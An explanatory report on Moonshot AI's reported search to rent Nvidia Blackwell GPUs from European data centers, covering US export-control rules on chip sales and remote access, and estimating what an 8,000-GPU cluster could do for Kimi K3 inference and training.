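# Moonshot's reported search for Nvidia chips in European data centers

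## Moonshot, its chips and the difference between buying and renting

In early November 2026, the US broadcaster CNBC reported that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had sought to rent at least 8,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe (Dobler, *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, the company wanted the chips mainly to run its existing models but also asked about capacity for training new ones.

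US export rules kept Chinese companies from buying these chips. Lawyers and trade reporters commonly interpreted the same rules as not restricting rentals, provided the chips stayed outside China.

### The company and its models

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in April 2023, four years after finishing a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, according to China Money Network (2026). Its investors include the Chinese internet groups Alibaba and Tencent and the venture capital firms IDG Capital and HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital China. In May 2026 it raised more than $2 billion at a valuation above $20 billion, from backers including the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned operator China Mobile. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that by September investors were valuing it at $50 billion in a round still under way. That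 valuation is high for a company with annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June, a figure reported in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investors are paying for growth, and Moonshot can only grow as fast as it finds chips to run its AI models for customers.

Moonshot has also filed confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong, where it hopes to raise $3 billion. Osawa reports in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* that the company first had to dismantle its original corporate structure, which had an overseas holding company at the top, after Chinese regulators changed their rules. Moonshot is now domiciled in China and has its head office in Beijing, which leaves little room to dispute that it is a Chinese company under US export law.

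Moonshot's models and chatbot are all called Kimi. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that determine its answers. Kimi K3, released on 17 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Moonshot describes K3 as the largest open-weight model in the world. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Moonshot also says that K3 rivals the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI on certain tasks.

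In practice, few people can run K3. Stored at one byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters fill 2.8 terabytes, roughly ten times the memory of an Nvidia B300, one of the larger Blackwell chips. Analysts cited by China Money Network expect most companies would struggle to host K3 themselves. So users go to Moonshot or to a cloud company that hosts the model, and the demand has strained Moonshot's computing capacity. In August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3 on their clouds, and it wanted up to 30% of the resulting revenue. Such a deal would shift some of the load onto other companies' hardware, but it would not help with the next model. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that by late July Moonshot was already planning a much larger Kimi K4 and looking for more Blackwell chips.

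On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers it had collected from Anthropic's Fable model, a practice known as distillation. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

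### GPUs, clusters and rented time

A GPU is a chip that does thousands of multiplications in parallel, while an ordinary processor works quickly through a few streams of instructions. GPUs suit AI models because the models consist largely of multiplications that do not depend on one another. Nvidia's B200 GPU can perform up to about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell generation includes the B200 and B300, along with the GB200 and GB300 systems that combine them with Nvidia's own processors.

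A cluster is a large number of GPUs connected by a fast network so they can work on one job. Eight thousand GPUs might be a thousand servers with eight GPUs each, all in one data center. The network matters as much as the number of GPUs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the agency's definition of a supercomputer is meant to cover thousands of processing cores in one location with a high-speed connection between them. It excludes computers that connect over long distances through the internet.

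Companies use clusters for two jobs, training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters. The developer repeatedly feeds in large quantities of data, measures how good the output is and adjusts the parameters to improve it. Moonshot trained K3 before releasing it in July. Inference is the computation that produces a reply when someone uses the trained model, for example when a programmer pastes faulty code into Kimi. A large training run occupies one closely connected cluster for weeks or months. Inference continues for as long as the model has customers, and an operator can divide it among separate groups of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. A company with a popular model and too few chips may therefore want a lot of inference capacity even if it has no training run planned.

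A company can rent GPUs instead of buying them. Amazon and Microsoft rent out GPUs alongside their many other businesses, while a neocloud, such as Nscale in London or Nebius in Amsterdam, is a company that mainly rents out GPUs. The customer logs in over the network, loads a model, sends data and gets results back, while the GPUs stay in the neocloud's building. This is called remote access, and Moonshot sought it from European neoclouds, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*.

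### What Chinese companies could not buy

The US controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. BIS justified them on the grounds that China could use AI models trained on advanced chips to modernize its military, including by designing weapons, and to run high-tech surveillance. The first rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made slower versions for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover those too.

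The resulting restriction is legally a license requirement. A seller must apply to BIS, which reviews the application under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it will refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. People often call the restriction a ban, and for Blackwell chips it worked as one in practice. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the United States barred the sale of the Blackwell line, including the GB300, to Chinese firms.

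The rules for less powerful chips changed more often. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits, but in April 2025 the US government began to require a license for it anyway. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant such licenses. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules more broadly. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and anything weaker when exported from the United States to users in China.

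The cut-off has two parts. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. To find the TPP, one multiplies the chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, and takes the highest result across the formats the chip supports. On Nvidia's published speeds:

- H200: about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, under the limit
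- B200: about 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, well over it

The B200 also fails on bandwidth, at about 8,000 gigabytes per second. No Blackwell chip of the sort Moonshot wanted comes near qualifying.

Even H200 exports had to meet a long list of conditions. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips before they were exported. The seller had to certify that American buyers would not wait longer as a result, and the Chinese recipient had to screen its own customers. If these conditions were met, BIS would consider the application on its merits, but could still refuse it. Under US law in 2026, then, sellers could export the H20 and H200 to China with a license, but in effect could not export Blackwell chips there.

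China has also restricted this trade. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, describes Moonshot as having got round both Chinese import controls and American export controls. But import controls apply to hardware entering China, so a company that rents GPUs in Europe also avoids those controls.

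### A ban that follows the headquarters

Moonshot could not avoid the US restrictions on chip sales to China simply by buying through a foreign subsidiary. Under BIS's October 2023 rule, a seller has needed a license since 17 November 2023 to supply advanced AI chips to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. That group covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement applies wherever the company itself operates. A seller would therefore need a license to supply Blackwell chips to a Moonshot subsidiary in the Netherlands, even if the chips stayed in a Dutch data center and Moonshot used them from Beijing over the network. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) gives the typical case of a cloud provider with a Chinese head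 office and a data center in a country to which the chips could otherwise go freely.

The reasoning is presumably that a GPU is useful to anyone who can log in to it, wherever the chip is. A control based only on the delivery address would have stopped Chinese companies from owning Blackwell chips in Shanghai but not in Amsterdam.

For about a year, however, exporters had some reason to doubt that this requirement still applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which also moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into a different part of the regulations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system, which raised the question of whether the older requirement had lapsed too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements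 Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes real uncertainty in the industry, and US officials were later examining whether firms had used a loophole to ship chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

BIS answered the exporters' question on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026): "The answer is yes." The requirement has applied since November 2023. BIS added that genuine data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had, at least until further notice.

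The one lasting effect of the move to a different paragraph is that sellers of the most powerful chips are now strictly liable. Under the 2023 version, a seller broke the rule only if it knew, or had good reason to know, that the buyer had a Chinese parent. As Hogan Lovells points out, a seller that ships these chips to a Chinese-owned buyer without a license now breaks the rule even if it didn't know who the owner was.

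The January 2026 relaxation did not extend to foreign subsidiaries either. BIS would consider an application to send H200s to a company in Beijing case by case, but it kept the presumption of denial for the same company's subsidiary in Singapore. A Chinese company that wanted to own Nvidia chips therefore had a better legal route at home than abroad.

### Why renting fell outside the ban

All these controls apply to exports, which send an item out of the United States; reexports, which send it from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which change its user or its use within a country. A European neocloud has usually already bought the GPUs it rents out. A neocloud without a Chinese parent could buy them in most of Europe without a license, because BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement against such buyers. The renter then receives the output of a computation.

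BIS (2009) first considered whether this amounts to an export in an advisory opinion, a letter that answers one company's question about its own circumstances. The company had asked about cloud computing and grid computing, which spreads work over many loosely connected machines. BIS replied that selling computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, since the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. Sending the customer controlled software or technical instructions would still be an export. US persons also still needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist certain missile programs, or chemical or biological weapons.

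BIS held to this view in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which found no export of software when foreign customers used programs on a US server without downloading them. The agency could have changed course in October 2023, when it wrote the headquarters rule. According to Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), BIS placed no restrictions on companies that rent out computing infrastructure and instead asked the public to comment on possible ones.

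In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) warned that companies might need a license to supply chips to a cloud provider that would use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in China. US persons might also need one to support such a provider. These requirements would apply if the supplier or US person knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS warned sellers against willful ignorance. It also threatened to blacklist foreign companies that trained such models, even if they had broken no rule. Neoclouds had to take the statement seriously, but it dealt with training for a narrow set of uses. It would not obviously have covered renting GPUs to Moonshot so that Kimi could answer customers' questions.

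This is why people commonly read the rules as letting Moonshot rent chips it could not buy. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to the 2009 and 2014 opinions and concludes that export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have required a license. Hess called this a loophole on 6 November. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* calls it a "perceived" loophole, which many people attribute to a gap in the agency's legal powers.

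The reading seems right on the published guidance, though it was less secure than the word "loophole" suggests. The 2009 letter covers only the facts its recipient described, including that the provider could not see what its customers were running, and BIS warned that different facts might bring different obligations. A contract for 8,000 GPUs with one named AI company looks quite unlike that arrangement. The headquarters requirement is also somewhat ambiguous, because the May 2026 guidance applies it to chips that are "for" a Chinese-headquartered company. If a neocloud orders new GPUs specifically to fill a contract with Moonshot, they could be considered "for" either company. I think treating them as "for" the neocloud fits the record better, since BIS is unlikely to have asked in 2023 whether to regulate rentals if the rule it was issuing already did so.

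BIS has since begun requiring a license for large rentals to Chinese companies, under a remote access rule that came into force on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipments, which suggests that the two had not matched before. But when it issued the rule, BIS also made assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls those assertions "contestable".

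## The November 2026 report

CNBC's report was out by 5 November 2026, two weeks before the remote access rule took effect. According to a summary Tom's Hardware published that day, Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data center to lease clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell GPUs for inference, and was also interested in capacity for training. Outlets in Taiwan, Germany and Brazil had picked up the story by 7 November. They agree on the outline but differ on how far the talks had gone and whom Moonshot had approached.

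### What Moonshot asked for

Moonshot was mainly interested in inference, which fits its situation at the time. In late July, Ferreira reported that the company did not have enough capacity to run K3 and had a waiting list for subscriptions. Extra GPUs for inference would have let Moonshot serve the people waiting to subscribe and bring in revenue almost at once.

The question about training clusters probably concerned Kimi K4. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reported that Moonshot was already looking for chips for K4 in July. If it had not found them by November, it would naturally have raised training with any operator that had thousands of Blackwell GPUs to rent. The link to K4 is inferred from the timing.

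Tom's Hardware describes Chinese labs as trying to export their data because they cannot import the GPUs. Renting abroad for training also risks exposing Moonshot's training data and the parameters of an unreleased model, since both would have to be on machines in another company's data center. Renting for inference on K3 mostly avoids this risk, because Moonshot would be sending its customers' questions and parameters that anyone can already download.

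The figure of 8,000 may be a total or the size of each cluster. Dobler writes that Moonshot wanted to rent at least 8,000 Blackwell GPUs in Europe, which sounds like a total. Tom's Hardware refers to "clusters with 8,000 or more GPUs" for inference and mentions training capacity separately, so each cluster might have had 8,000 GPUs, and the training capacity might have been additional. "At least 8,000" is true on either reading, so it is the safer figure.

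A company that only wanted to answer users' questions would not need 8,000 GPUs on one fast network. Moonshot may have wanted the option of switching the cluster to training later, or it may have found one large supplier easier to deal with than ten small ones.

### "In talks", "seeking" or "wanted to rent"

The retellings describe different stages of a deal. The Tom's Hardware article says that Moonshot "is in talks", but its headline says only that the company "looked at" European data centers. Hess writes that Moonshot is "seeking" remote access. Dobler's headline says that it is looking for computing power, and his summary says that it wanted to rent. Antonelli (2026), in *Startup chinesa tenta contornar restrições dos EUA para acessar chips da Nvidia*, writes that the company is negotiating a rental.

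A company can seek GPUs even if every operator turns it down, but talks require an operator willing to discuss the idea. "Negotiating" suggests that the two sides had also begun discussing terms. The wording "in talks with at least one European data center" is probably the best guide to CNBC's own report, since it is the most specific and Tom's Hardware attributes it directly to CNBC. The weaker wordings are consistent with it. None of the wordings supports the claim that Moonshot had rented the chips.

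The accounts also differ on who the other party was. Tom's Hardware mentions a data center, while Hess mentions neoclouds. Hess's term is more informative because neoclouds rent out GPUs, whereas some data center companies provide only the building, power and cooling for their tenants' servers. Such a company could not have leased GPUs to Moonshot unless it also owned some. Hess's plural may overstate how many companies were involved.

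Four articles in three days show how far the story spread, but they add little to the evidence for it, because Tom's Hardware and Dobler both credit CNBC and Hess's headline has the word "reportedly". The number of people who spoke to CNBC, and their positions, would matter more. Someone at a neocloud could describe the request reliably but might know little about Moonshot's other options, while someone at Moonshot would know what the company intended to do with the chips. The phrase "at least one" slightly suggests a source on the European side, since it would be natural for someone who knew of one set of talks and could not rule out others. This is weak evidence, because a careful reporter might use the same phrase whoever the source was.

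### The missing terms

None of the four headlines or summaries includes the operator's name, the country, the price, the length of the lease or the exact chip. CNBC probably did not publish the operator's name, because other outlets would have put it in their headlines. The exact chip matters for inference because "Blackwell" covers several products. A B300 has about 50% more memory than a B200, so Moonshot would need fewer B300s to hold each copy of K3.

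Another Chinese company's rental gives a rough idea of the price. The hardware news site Wccftech, citing the Financial Times, reports that Tencent, one of Moonshot's investors, gained access to B200 chips through Datasection, a Japanese neocloud. Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts for a significant portion of its 15,000 Blackwell processors with one large customer, which people familiar with the arrangement identified as Tencent.

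Even if the contracts covered all 15,000 processors, the price would be at least $80,000 per processor. At that price, 8,000 would cost $640 million, or more if Tencent's share was smaller. That is roughly two years of Moonshot's revenue at the June annual rate of $300 million. The company could have afforded this with the money it raised in May, particularly if it spread the payments over several years, and a shorter lease would have cost less. The estimate still suggests the European plan was a major commitment for a company of Moonshot's size.

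Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party. Moonshot could also have used an intermediary, and the data center operator would then have signed a contract with a company that was not necessarily Chinese.

It would also help to know whether the GPUs were already running in Europe. Renting out existing GPUs would have been legally safer than ordering new ones for Moonshot, because the new ones might have counted as chips "for" a Chinese company.

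### Why the request was not itself a breach

Hess and Antonelli both present the plan as a way around the US restrictions, and neither calls it a violation. US export regulations forbid soliciting a violation as well as committing one, so Moonshot's request was lawful only if the rental was. The rental was lawful under the interpretation common in early November, because BIS had not treated remote access as an export. In July, Ferreira had likewise said that buying Blackwell chips was illegal but renting them was apparently allowed unless Congress passed the proposed Remote Access Security Act.

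Nothing in the reported request points to facts that would have changed this, such as a Chinese-owned operator or a known military intelligence use.

At least one senior US official seemed to take a stricter view. In his July post about K3, Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and of accessing GB300s in Thailand. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he regarded this as a breach of US export rules. If using chips in Thailand over a network broke the rules, doing the same in Europe would have too. But Kratsios made the two accusations together, and acquiring the servers without a license would have been a breach under any reading of the rules. BIS, not his office, administers those rules, and a post by a White House official does not replace its published guidance.

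The post shows that a European operator would have been taking a risk even if its lawyers approved the contract. The Information reported in July that BIS was formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot had access to advanced US chips. Bessent had also raised the possibility of sanctions, which could have made it very hard for an operator to keep serving Moonshot or collect its payments, whatever the export rules allowed.

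### Responses and outcome

The headlines and summaries of the four retellings include no reply from Moonshot, Nvidia or a data center operator. This is weak evidence that Moonshot did not prominently deny the report, because news outlets tend to mention denials early. When Bloomberg reported days later that Moonshot had rented Nvidia servers inside China, Stan (2026) noted in the summary of *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that the company disputed the documents. In July neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had responded to requests for comment on Kratsios's accusations.

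It is unclear what became of the European talks. They probably ended without a deal, because a rental of this size to a Chinese company has required a US license since 19 November, and the talks had apparently not produced a contract when CNBC reported on them. Moonshot gave up a smaller plan in Indonesia because of the new rule. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that it dropped the agreement in the week the US announced the rule.

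## What a cluster of 8,000 Blackwell chips could do

With 8,000 Blackwell GPUs, Moonshot could have run about 125 to 1,000 copies of Kimi K3, depending on how many GPUs it gave each copy. That would be enough for a few hundred thousand long coding sessions a day. The same GPUs could probably have repeated K3's main training run in one to two months. These are estimates, and the exact chip is unknown. The inference estimates assume B300s because engineers have published measurements of K3 running on them. The training estimate assumes B200s, though the B300 is about as fast at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

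### Fitting K3 into memory

K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. K3 uses so few parameters at a time because it is a mixture-of-experts model, with 896 groups of parameters, called experts, of which it uses 16 for each token. The next token may require different experts, so all 2.8 trillion parameters have to stay in memory. The 104 billion active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token takes.

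At 4 bits per parameter, K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, half its size at one byte per parameter. The files Moonshot released are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). Moonshot's 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for every 32 parameters, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists several parts of the model, including the attention layers, that Moonshot did not compress to 4 bits.

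A typical server with eight B200s has roughly 1.4 to 1.5 terabytes of GPU memory, slightly too little to hold K3. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the model does not fit on one B200 server. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes, enough to hold K3 with about 0.7 terabytes to spare. A cluster of 8,000 chips could therefore hold at most 1,000 copies of K3 if the chips were B300s, or 500 if they were B200s, because each copy would need two B200 servers.

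In practice Moonshot would probably have run fewer, larger copies. Besides the parameters, the GPUs have to hold a cache of intermediate results for each conversation, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. Chen and colleagues found that eight B300s had room to cache about 3.25 million tokens. In the coding sessions they replayed, the model typically had 142,000 tokens of input at each turn, so about 23 such sessions would fill the space. But throughput stopped rising once more than eight sessions ran at the same time. The GPUs then kept discarding cached results they soon needed again.

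vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, gives eight GB300s as the minimum to run the model and recommends several servers for real traffic. Nvidia has published layouts with 16 GB300s. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more GPUs. At 64 GPUs per copy, 8,000 would run 125 copies of it, each serving far more users than a copy on eight GPUs could.

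By November Moonshot had a newer model, K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that Moonshot trained the finished model further instead of starting again. Spheron reports that K3.1 Pro's files are the same size as K3's and that it also runs on eight B300s, so the estimates for K3 should roughly apply to it.

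### Tokens per second

An operator can use a GPU to serve many people slowly or a few people quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured this trade-off in August 2026 by replaying recorded coding sessions. Multiplying its results by 8,000 gives these estimates:

| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | Measured per GPU (tokens per second) | Estimate for 8,000 GPUs | Of which output |
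|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7,855 | 63 million | 200,000 |
| 50 | 6,083 | 49 million | 150,000 |
| 100 | 4,051 | 32 million | 100,000 |
| 200 | 2,027 | 16 million | 50,000 |

The totals are so large because they include the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, and most of what it reads is already in the cache. The median turn in these sessions had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, so output made up about 0.3% of the total. The last column applies that share to the totals. Because it uses the median turn in place of the average, the output figures could easily be off by a factor of two.

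At 50 tokens per second for each user, the cluster would handle about 340 turns a second, or 30 million a day. A typical session had 65 turns, so the cluster could handle about 450,000 sessions a day if every GPU were always busy. Half that number is more realistic because customers do not spread their work evenly over 24 hours.

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports a second set of measurements, from engineers who worked with Moonshot and Nvidia. Eight GB300s running 48 coding sessions at once produced 541 output tokens per second. At that rate, 8,000 GPUs would produce about 540,000 tokens per second. That is over three times the estimate for 50 tokens per second per user, but each user would get only about 11.

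Shorter conversations allow much more output. In a setup tuned for volume, LMSYS measured 2,633 tokens per second per GPU, counting both input and output. At eight input tokens per output token, a ratio common in older benchmarks, 8,000 GPUs would generate about 2.3 million output tokens per second. A reasonable range for the whole cluster is therefore 50,000 to 2 million output tokens per second, from fast service for long coding sessions to short chats.

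### Rent, revenue and power

SemiAnalysis puts the rent for a B300 at $2.26 an hour from the largest cloud companies, $2.52 from a neocloud and $3.00 at retail. Renting 8,000 GPUs for a year, or about 70 million GPU-hours, would cost between $158 million and $210 million, with the neocloud price coming to about $177 million. An operator might well have charged Moonshot extra for the risk of sanctions, and every extra 50 cents per GPU-hour would add $35 million a year.

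Tencent's reported contracts in Japan worked out at $80,000 or more per processor. At a rental rate of $2.52 an hour per processor, $80,000 pays for a little over three and a half years. On Tencent's terms, 8,000 processors would cost at least $640 million, probably for a lease of several years.

A busy cluster could take in roughly $940 million a year, more than five times its rent. Moonshot AI charges developers $0.30 per million tokens for cached input, $3 for other input and $15 for output, and says that over 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache. At those prices, a typical coding turn brings in about 9 cents. The annual figure is based on 340 turns a second.

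Moonshot would have earned less than that, since some GPUs would have been idle at quiet times and heavy subscribers may pay less per token than developers do. But at list prices, the cluster would need to run at only about a fifth of full load to cover its rent. Renting at this scale made commercial sense for a company that was turning customers away.

Power is a smaller cost. An eight-GPU Blackwell server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, according to Nvidia's specifications, so a thousand servers need 14 megawatts. Adding 10% for networking and storage, then 20% for cooling and losses, gives about 19 megawatts. Running at full load for a year would use around 165 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about $17 million at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or a tenth of the rent. Even very cheap electricity could have lowered Moonshot's bill only slightly.

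### What the cluster could train

Researchers usually describe the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A B200 can perform at most about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but in a large run the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If they reach 40% of the maximum, the whole cluster manages:

8,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

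Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The 40% utilization is the least certain input. It is a good result for a run of this size, and mixture-of-experts models often do worse because their GPUs constantly have to send tokens to the GPUs that hold the right experts. At 25%, the 90-day total falls to 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot could also do much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on a B200. At 30% of that higher speed, the total would be 8.4 × 10²⁵.

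The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly six times its active parameters multiplied by its training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for K2. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on roughly 15 trillion more.

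The K3 estimate assumes 30 trillion training tokens, about as many as K2.5 was trained on in total. For comparison, the table makes the same assumption for V4 Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The two versions of K4 are hypothetical.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Days on 8,000 B200s at 40% |
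|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | about 30 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 30 |
| K4 with twice K3's active parameters | 208 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 60 |
| K4 with twice the active parameters and tokens | 208 billion | 60 trillion (assumed) | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 120 |

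Training K3 on this cluster takes almost exactly one day per trillion tokens, so a run with 50 trillion tokens would last 50 days. Lowering utilization to 25% would lengthen the 30-day run to 48 days.

Renting the cluster for thirty days at the neocloud price would cost about $15 million. Developing K3 must have cost far more, because a developer also pays for staff, data, experiments, failed runs and the training that follows the main run. Still, 8,000 Blackwell GPUs would have been enough to train a successor to K3 within a few months.

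The number of operations is also an imperfect guide to how good a model will be. Moonshot says changes to K3's design and training let it use computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. If so, K3's estimated 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations were equivalent to about 4.7 × 10²⁵ with K2's design and training, nearly 16 times as many as K2's own run used. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

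### How inference and training clusters differ

The biggest technical difference between training and inference is the network they need. In training, all 8,000 GPUs work on one set of parameters and regularly have to combine their results before they can continue, so they need fast connections across the whole cluster. In inference, the GPUs that share a copy of K3 also exchange results constantly, and LMSYS got some of its largest speed gains by making those exchanges faster. But separate copies don't need such connections to each other. Moonshot could have spread 125 groups of 64 GPUs over several cities and served its users about as well as from one building, though it could not have trained K4 efficiently that way.

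Inference software can also divide the work within a group of GPUs. LMSYS assigned some to reading prompts and others to writing answers, and changed the proportions to favor either total output or speed for each user. Training demands more of storage, because the developer has to save the state of the whole job at intervals. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, had to rebuild parts of their system because adjusting all of K3's parameters strained its training, communication and storage software. An operator that had built a cheap cluster for inference might not have been able to offer it for training.

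Location matters more for inference, because a customer is waiting for the reply. But if a message takes 0.2 seconds to travel from East Asia to Europe and back, the delay adds up to only 13 seconds over a 65-turn coding session, while writing the answers at 50 tokens per second takes nearly ten minutes. Moonshot could therefore have served customers in Asia from Europe with little loss of speed, though sending Chinese users' data abroad might have raised legal problems in China.

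Training and inference also suit leases of different lengths. Once a training run ends, the developer may not need such a large cluster until the next one. An operator that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on GPUs will usually want a long lease, which is easier for a customer to accept if it has steady inference work to run.

Interruptions disrupt training more than inference. If each GPU, together with its share of the server and cables, failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 8,000 would have a failure about every five and a half hours. One failure can stop an entire training job, which then has to resume from the last saved state. A failure during inference stops one copy of the model, and the operator can send that copy's users to another.

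Despite these differences, the GPUs are the same. If an operator has connected all of them with a fast network, the customer can switch from inference to training by loading different software. Training is harder on a cluster that has fast links only within small groups of GPUs.

Some kinds of training also consist largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. LMSYS did this with K3 on 64 GB300s, with the inference and training software taking turns on the same GPUs. In 12 hours, the model's score on 30 competition mathematics problems rose from 43% to 77%. This light form of training adjusted a small add-on and left K3's own parameters unchanged. A company with thousands of GPUs could run much larger jobs of the same kind.

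So a lease "mainly for inference" could also have helped Moonshot improve its models. K3.1 Pro was made without repeating the main training run, and Franzen reports that it overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

### Why Moonshot wanted inference capacity

The best-supported explanation is that Moonshot had more customers than it could serve. The July waiting list is one sign, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says Moonshot also had to pause new subscriptions, which companies rarely do by choice. This evidence was about four months old when CNBC published its report, and Moonshot may have found other GPUs in the meantime. But it had also released a better model in October, which would have brought in more users.

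Prices are weaker evidence of the same shortage. On 30 July, Chen and colleagues found that no provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, charged less for K3 than Moonshot's own $3 for input and $15 for output. Anyone could download K3, and by SemiAnalysis' figures a provider could have charged half as much and still covered its GPU rent. The lack of cheaper offers suggests that GPUs able to run K3 were scarce. But the weights had been out for only three days, and Moonshot's license terms may also have kept prices up.

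Revenue growth helps explain the size of the request. In April, CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of over $100 million. By June, before K3 came out, it had reached $300 million. At list prices, 8,000 B300s at half load would bring in about $470 million a year. Moonshot would have needed that many only if it expected its revenue to more than double, which was reasonable given how fast it was growing. Demand for inference is therefore enough to explain all 8,000 GPUs, without assuming that Moonshot secretly wanted them for training.

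There is less evidence that Moonshot chose Europe to be near its customers. It sets its developer prices in dollars, which suggests it wants business abroad, and some European companies may prefer a provider that keeps their data in Europe. But Moonshot also looked for GPUs in Indonesia, so it probably looked wherever an operator had Blackwell chips and could legally rent them out.

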